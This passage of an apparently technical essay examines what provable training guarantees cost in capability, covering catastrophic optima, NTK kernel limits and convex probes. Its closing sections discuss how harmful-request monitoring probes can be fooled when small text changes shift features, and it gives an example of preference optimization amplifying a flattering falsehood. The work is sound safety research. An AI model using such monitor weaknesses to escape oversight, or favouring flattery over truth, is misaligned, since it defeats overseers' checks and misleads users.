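Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that catastrophic optima are the normal case for highly capable agents. They study objectives that score only outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. An agent knows its environment fully and maximizes a proxy for what people want. To keep the expected result above a safety threshold, the proxy must contain at least

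D/p

bits of information about people's true preferences. Here p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value an agent would achieve by optimizing an unrelated reward.

If the threshold is 0.5, the unrelated reward yields at most 0.001 after an allowance for its variability, and p is one in a million, then D is about 4 and the proxy needs 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. But for a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that millions or billions of outcomes might be needed. The alarming conclusion depends on those estimates and on the assumption that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about others. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes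 with equal value, but still assumes no generalization between groups.

The same paper proves that optimizing even a proxy with very little information can improve on the starting point if a penalty keeps the agent close to its original behavior. Stopping training early can have a similar effect. A developer who relied on training to stop short of the optimum would lose that protection if a landscape theorem guaranteed that training reached it. The developer can avoid this by putting the penalty into the objective, as preference training does, so that the optimum itself stays close to the original behavior.

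### Inspecting the optimum in advance

Knowing the optimum also lets people reject it. In the railway example, anyone who works out the optimum will foresee the crash before the system controls any trains, and can then correct the objective. If nobody knows where training will end, people may discover the problem only after training or deployment.

Inspecting the minima for bad behavior is practical in some cases. For preference training, a developer can calculate the odds between any two answers at the optimum, because the normalizing constant cancels. Suppose a reward model scores a flattering falsehood 1 point above the truth. At β = 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds in favor of the falsehood by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The developer can calculate this before training and repair the reward model. In robust control, the objective is already the worst-case quantity that the specification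 limits, so there is less to inspect.

Marklund and colleagues counter that people can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but there are too many possible failures to list. Inspecting the optimum on chosen examples can therefore miss failures, just as testing a trained model can. Even a complete description of the optimum can be uninformative. For example, the optimum for predicting human text is a perfect predictor, but knowing this does not tell us what it would write in response to a new prompt.

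Inspection therefore gives a guarantee only when people can prove something about the optimum for every relevant input. They can do this for the linear controllers and small decision trees above, and for some tasks with a precise criterion. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point to theorem proving, where a sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs of the stated theorem, which are what people wanted.

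One proposal is to check the finished model against many requirements that were not used in its training. Each requirement has its own data, a loss between 0 and 1, and a limit on that loss. The test draws 922 requirements at random, uses 35 fresh examples for each, and passes the model only if it stays within the limit on every one. A model that exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 1 percent of all requirements has at most a 1 percent chance of passing.

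This test needs about 32,000 examples and works however the model was trained, so it does not depend on the landscape. Like the error rates in debate, it does not show where the remaining failures occur. It also covers only the kinds of requirement people thought to include, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that represent what people want.

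## What capability the restrictions cost

All models with strong landscape theorems are restricted in some way, which usually limits what they can learn. Researchers have measured this loss of capability at the largest scale in very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training.

### Networks that stay close to linear

For small changes to its weights θ, a network's output on an input v is approximately

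f(θ, v) ≈ f(θ₀, v) + ∇f(θ₀, v) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point and ∇f lists the slope of the output with respect to each weight. The right-hand side can still be a complicated function of v, but it is linear in θ, so the squared error is convex. Training depends on how similar the slopes are at different inputs, which the neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures:

k(v, v′) = ∇f(θ₀, v) · ∇f(θ₀, v′).

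If k(v, v′) is large, a training step that raises the output at v also raises it at v′. Let H be the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, u the network's outputs on them, and y the labels. If training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, then

du/dt = −H(u − y).

If the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of H is positive, the error shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t). If the outputs also start at zero, the trained model's output at any input v is k(v)ᵀH⁻¹y, where k(v) lists the kernel values between v and the training inputs. This formula gives the model's output at every input, so it settles claim 4 of the safety argument as well as claims 1 to 3.

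A wide version of the running example shows why width makes the approximation accurate. It replaces the product xy with (1/√m) Σ xⱼyⱼ, a sum over m pairs of weights. Every weight starts at +1 or −1, with equal signs in half the pairs and opposite signs in the rest, so the sum starts at zero. Training must raise it to 1. With four pairs, the weights change by 21 to 27 percent and the kernel by 12 percent. With 10,000 pairs, the weights change by only about 0.5 percent and the kernel by 0.005 percent, because the increase is spread over many more weights.

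*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proved that this also happens in deep ReLU networks. If the network is wide enough and its output is suitably scaled down, then for any given test input, the trained network's output is, with high probability, within ε of the kernel formula's value. The required width is polynomial in the number of samples and in 1/λ₀. The result extends to a very large finite set of test inputs, but not to all inputs at once.

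### What fixed features cost

The linearized model's features are the slopes ∇f(θ₀, v), which depend only on the random starting weights. Ordinary training changes the inner layers so they compute features suited to the task. According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), Yang and Hu showed in 2021 that word embeddings from the infinite-width NTK were useless for word analogies. The same paper argues that tiny changes across infinitely many neurons can add up, and proposes a way to recover features from them.

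Fixed features can also require far more data. Suppose an input has 100 random bits, each +1 or −1, and the label depends on three unknown bits a, b and c:

y = a + b + c + abc.

With n examples, a kernel method can only return combinations of n functions, one for each training input. The choice of these functions does not depend on the labels. There are 161,700 possible products of three bits, and they are uncorrelated with one another. Even if we add all 100 single bits to the n functions for free, the combinations can capture on average at most a fraction (n + 100)/161,700 of the product abc. The mean squared error, averaged over all choices of the three bits, is therefore at least

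1 − (n + 100)/161,700.

Getting it below ½ takes more than 80,750 examples, whichever kernel we choose in advance.

A method that can pick its features needs far fewer examples. The average of y times a bit is 1 for each of the three hidden bits and 0 for every other bit. With 1,300 examples, all 100 estimates are within ½ of these values with at least 99 percent probability, which is enough to identify the hidden bits and leaves only eight combinations of them to fit. The first gradient step of a neuron with weights near zero uses these same averages. For d bits, the number of examples needed grows like d³ for the kernel and like log d for the other method. This advantage depends on the single-bit terms, because the averages are all 0 for a parity such as abc alone.

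Zimmermann and colleagues cite a more general 2022 result by Damian and coauthors, who proved that gradient descent on a network needs fewer samples than kernel methods to learn polynomials that depend on a few directions of the input. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar difference for judging whether two symbols are the same. Networks whose features barely changed during training needed much more data, and their accuracy depended strongly on input size.

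Kernel predictors also take a lot of computation to run, because they add up one term per training example. Furman and colleagues point out that if a function takes an enormous number of examples to learn this way, evaluating it takes a similarly enormous amount of computation.

### The measured gap

In 2019, Arora and colleagues' best kernel classified 77.4 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, while their best ordinary network classified 83.8 percent correctly. Neither used common aids such as data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images.

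In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) used augmentation to expand the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold. The table compares their kernels with the best results they list for finite networks of the same type. Those networks also used augmentation, though not necessarily the same kind.

| Network type | Infinite width (kernel) | Finite width |
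|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 64.1% | 69.4% |
| Convolutional, without pooling | 81.3% | 85.6% |
| Convolutional, with pooling | 91.2% | 96.0% |

In the last row, the kernel makes more than twice as many errors as the finite network. But on Tiny ImageNet without augmentation, the kernel reached 44.7 percent, between published results of 43.1 and 45.4 percent for two modern networks. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, also found that kernels beat plainly trained finite networks of the first two types. Weight decay and large step sizes improved the finite networks, and both take training out of the nearly linear regime.

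Fixed features seem to explain much of the remaining gap. Milsom, Anson and Aitchison built a kernel method that adjusts its kernels during training (*Stochastic Kernel Regularisation Improves Generalisation in Deep Kernel Machines*, 2024). It reached 94.5 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the roughly 95 percent of standard networks. But the guarantee above requires H to stay constant, so it doesn't cover a kernel that changes during training.

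Training with a convex objective can also require a lot of computation or storage. Lee and colleagues linearized a finite convolutional network with pooling and trained it for more than 10 million steps. It still fitted less than 90 percent of the training images, because some eigenvalues of H were extremely small compared with others. Solving directly for the final answer avoids this problem but requires H, which took Adlam and colleagues about 100 terabytes to store for 5 million examples. For ten trillion training tokens, H would have 10²⁶ entries. Approximations need less storage, but all those Adlam and colleagues tested were less accurate.

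*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) provides the closest comparison for language. Zhong and Andreas froze a transformer's inner layers at random values and trained only the embeddings and the output layer. This is not the NTK regime, since the embeddings can change a great deal, but it also prevents the inner layers from learning. On simple children's stories, the frozen model's loss was 2.64, compared with 1.35 for fully trained models. A loss of 2.64 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 14 equally likely tokens, and 1.35 to a choice among about 4. The frozen model's text was mostly grammatical but made little sense.

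Training only the output layer is a convex problem. On addition modulo 199, a model trained this way fitted 48 percent of the training examples but got only 0.4 percent of new ones right, which is no better than guessing. Training the token embeddings as well raised both figures to 100 percent.

### The provable models compared

The table covers models that compute a function of an input. The last column uses the numbering of the safety argument: (1) no spurious minima, (2) feasible training, (3) real data, (4) minima that behave alike, and (5) behavior that meets the specification.

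| Model | What it can compute | Cost of training | Largest demonstration | Claims established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed neural kernel | Weighted sums of similarities to training examples | Storage grows with the square of the number of examples | 5 million images | 1–4 |
| Deep linear network | Linear functions | Can rise steeply with depth | Mainly a tool for theory | 1, including on real data |
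| Tree tensor network | Any logical formula that uses each input once, among others | Infeasible for some targets | Numerical checks with 8 inputs | 1, for minimum-norm points and realizable targets |
| Shallow ReLU network with a linear skip | Sums of ReLUs plus a linear function | No bound known | Theory only | 1, for Gaussian inputs and certain teachers |
| Shallow ReLU network as a convex program | Sums of ReLUs | Exponential in the rank of the data | ImageNet, with sampled patterns and no certificate | 1–3, for low-rank data |
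| Next-token model with small embeddings | Next-token probabilities given one token | Polynomial | 16,384 tokens | A low average loss, without 1 |
| Linear controller | Linear feedback | Polynomial | Standard control problems | 1–5, if the system is linear and known |

The models with the strongest guarantees have fixed features or compute only linear functions. Tree tensor networks and the skip network can learn features, but their theorems do not guarantee fast training. This is a limit of current proofs, and nobody has shown that feature learning rules out a full guarantee.

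### Convex parts on top of a large model

A developer can avoid much of the capability loss by restricting only one part of a system. For example, they can freeze a large model and train a new output layer on its features h(v). The new layer might be a reward model or a probe, which is a small classifier that detects, for example, whether a request is harmful.

With a logistic loss and a weight penalty (μ/2)‖w‖², this problem has a single minimum w*, and any weights w satisfy

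‖w − w*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖/μ,

where L is the full training objective. The score at any input v is therefore within ‖h(v)‖ · ‖∇L(w)‖/μ of the optimal score. If μ is 0.01, the gradient has length 10⁻⁶ and no feature vector is longer than 100, every score is within 0.01 of its value at the optimum. This endpoint check takes one pass over the stored training features and holds for all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. It establishes claims 1 to 4 for the output layer.

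Accuracy can be good because the features come from unrestricted training. Feng and Pilanci's convex network on a frozen 8-billion-parameter model did at least as well as DPO on all three of their datasets, but Zhong and Andreas's output layers, which had only random features, failed on most tasks. Zhu and colleagues fixed an image classifier's output layer in advance without losing accuracy. Most of the capability is therefore in the features, which the guarantee does not cover.

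If a harmful request produces the same features as a harmless one, any probe gives both the same score. A proof about the probe establishes the score for each feature vector, but not which texts produce that vector. If the probe's weight vector has length 5, a shift of 0.2 in the features can change the score by 1, and the proof puts no limit on how small a change to the text could cause that shift. Further training of the large model also changes the features, so the developer would have to train and check the probe again.

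Linearized fine-tuning goes further by adjusting all the weights, using a linear approximation around the pretrained model. Its features are the slopes of the pretrained model's output with respect to its weights, which are far more useful than random features. In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) extend NTK theory to pretrained starting points and prove convergence for fine-tuning attention layers.

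Ordinary fine-tuning does not always keep a model close to its linear approximation. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) adds a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights to keep it close, but too strong a penalty hurts performance. For squared error, the paper bounds the difference between the fine-tuned model and its linear approximation by an amount that grows in proportion to training time. Deploying the linearized model itself would remove the need for this bound, but the pretrained model would still be unverified.

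### Where the cost is acceptable

The restrictions currently reduce capability too much for a general-purpose model. The best fixed kernels make about twice as many errors as ordinary networks on a ten-class image task, and the example with three hidden bits shows that the extra data they need can grow quickly with the size of the input. Language involves many combinations of features like the one in that example, and an exact kernel already needs more storage than is practical.

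Small components lose less capability under the restrictions, especially when data are scarce. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2019) found that their kernel beat a standard 34-layer network by 1 to 3 percentage points when both were trained on 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 images. Adlam and colleagues used a kernel to predict how mutations affect a virus protein used in gene therapy. It beat the best reported results on three of six tests and fell short on the other three.

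The guarantee is most useful when a component's inputs are quantities that people can measure and understand, such as a machine's speed and temperature. The specification can then refer to those quantities directly, and the proof doesn't have to rely on an unverified network. A probe that monitors a language model lacks this advantage because its inputs are features computed by that model. Making the probe's training objective convex reduces accuracy only slightly and rules out bad local minima, but whether the probe catches a harmful request still depends on those features.
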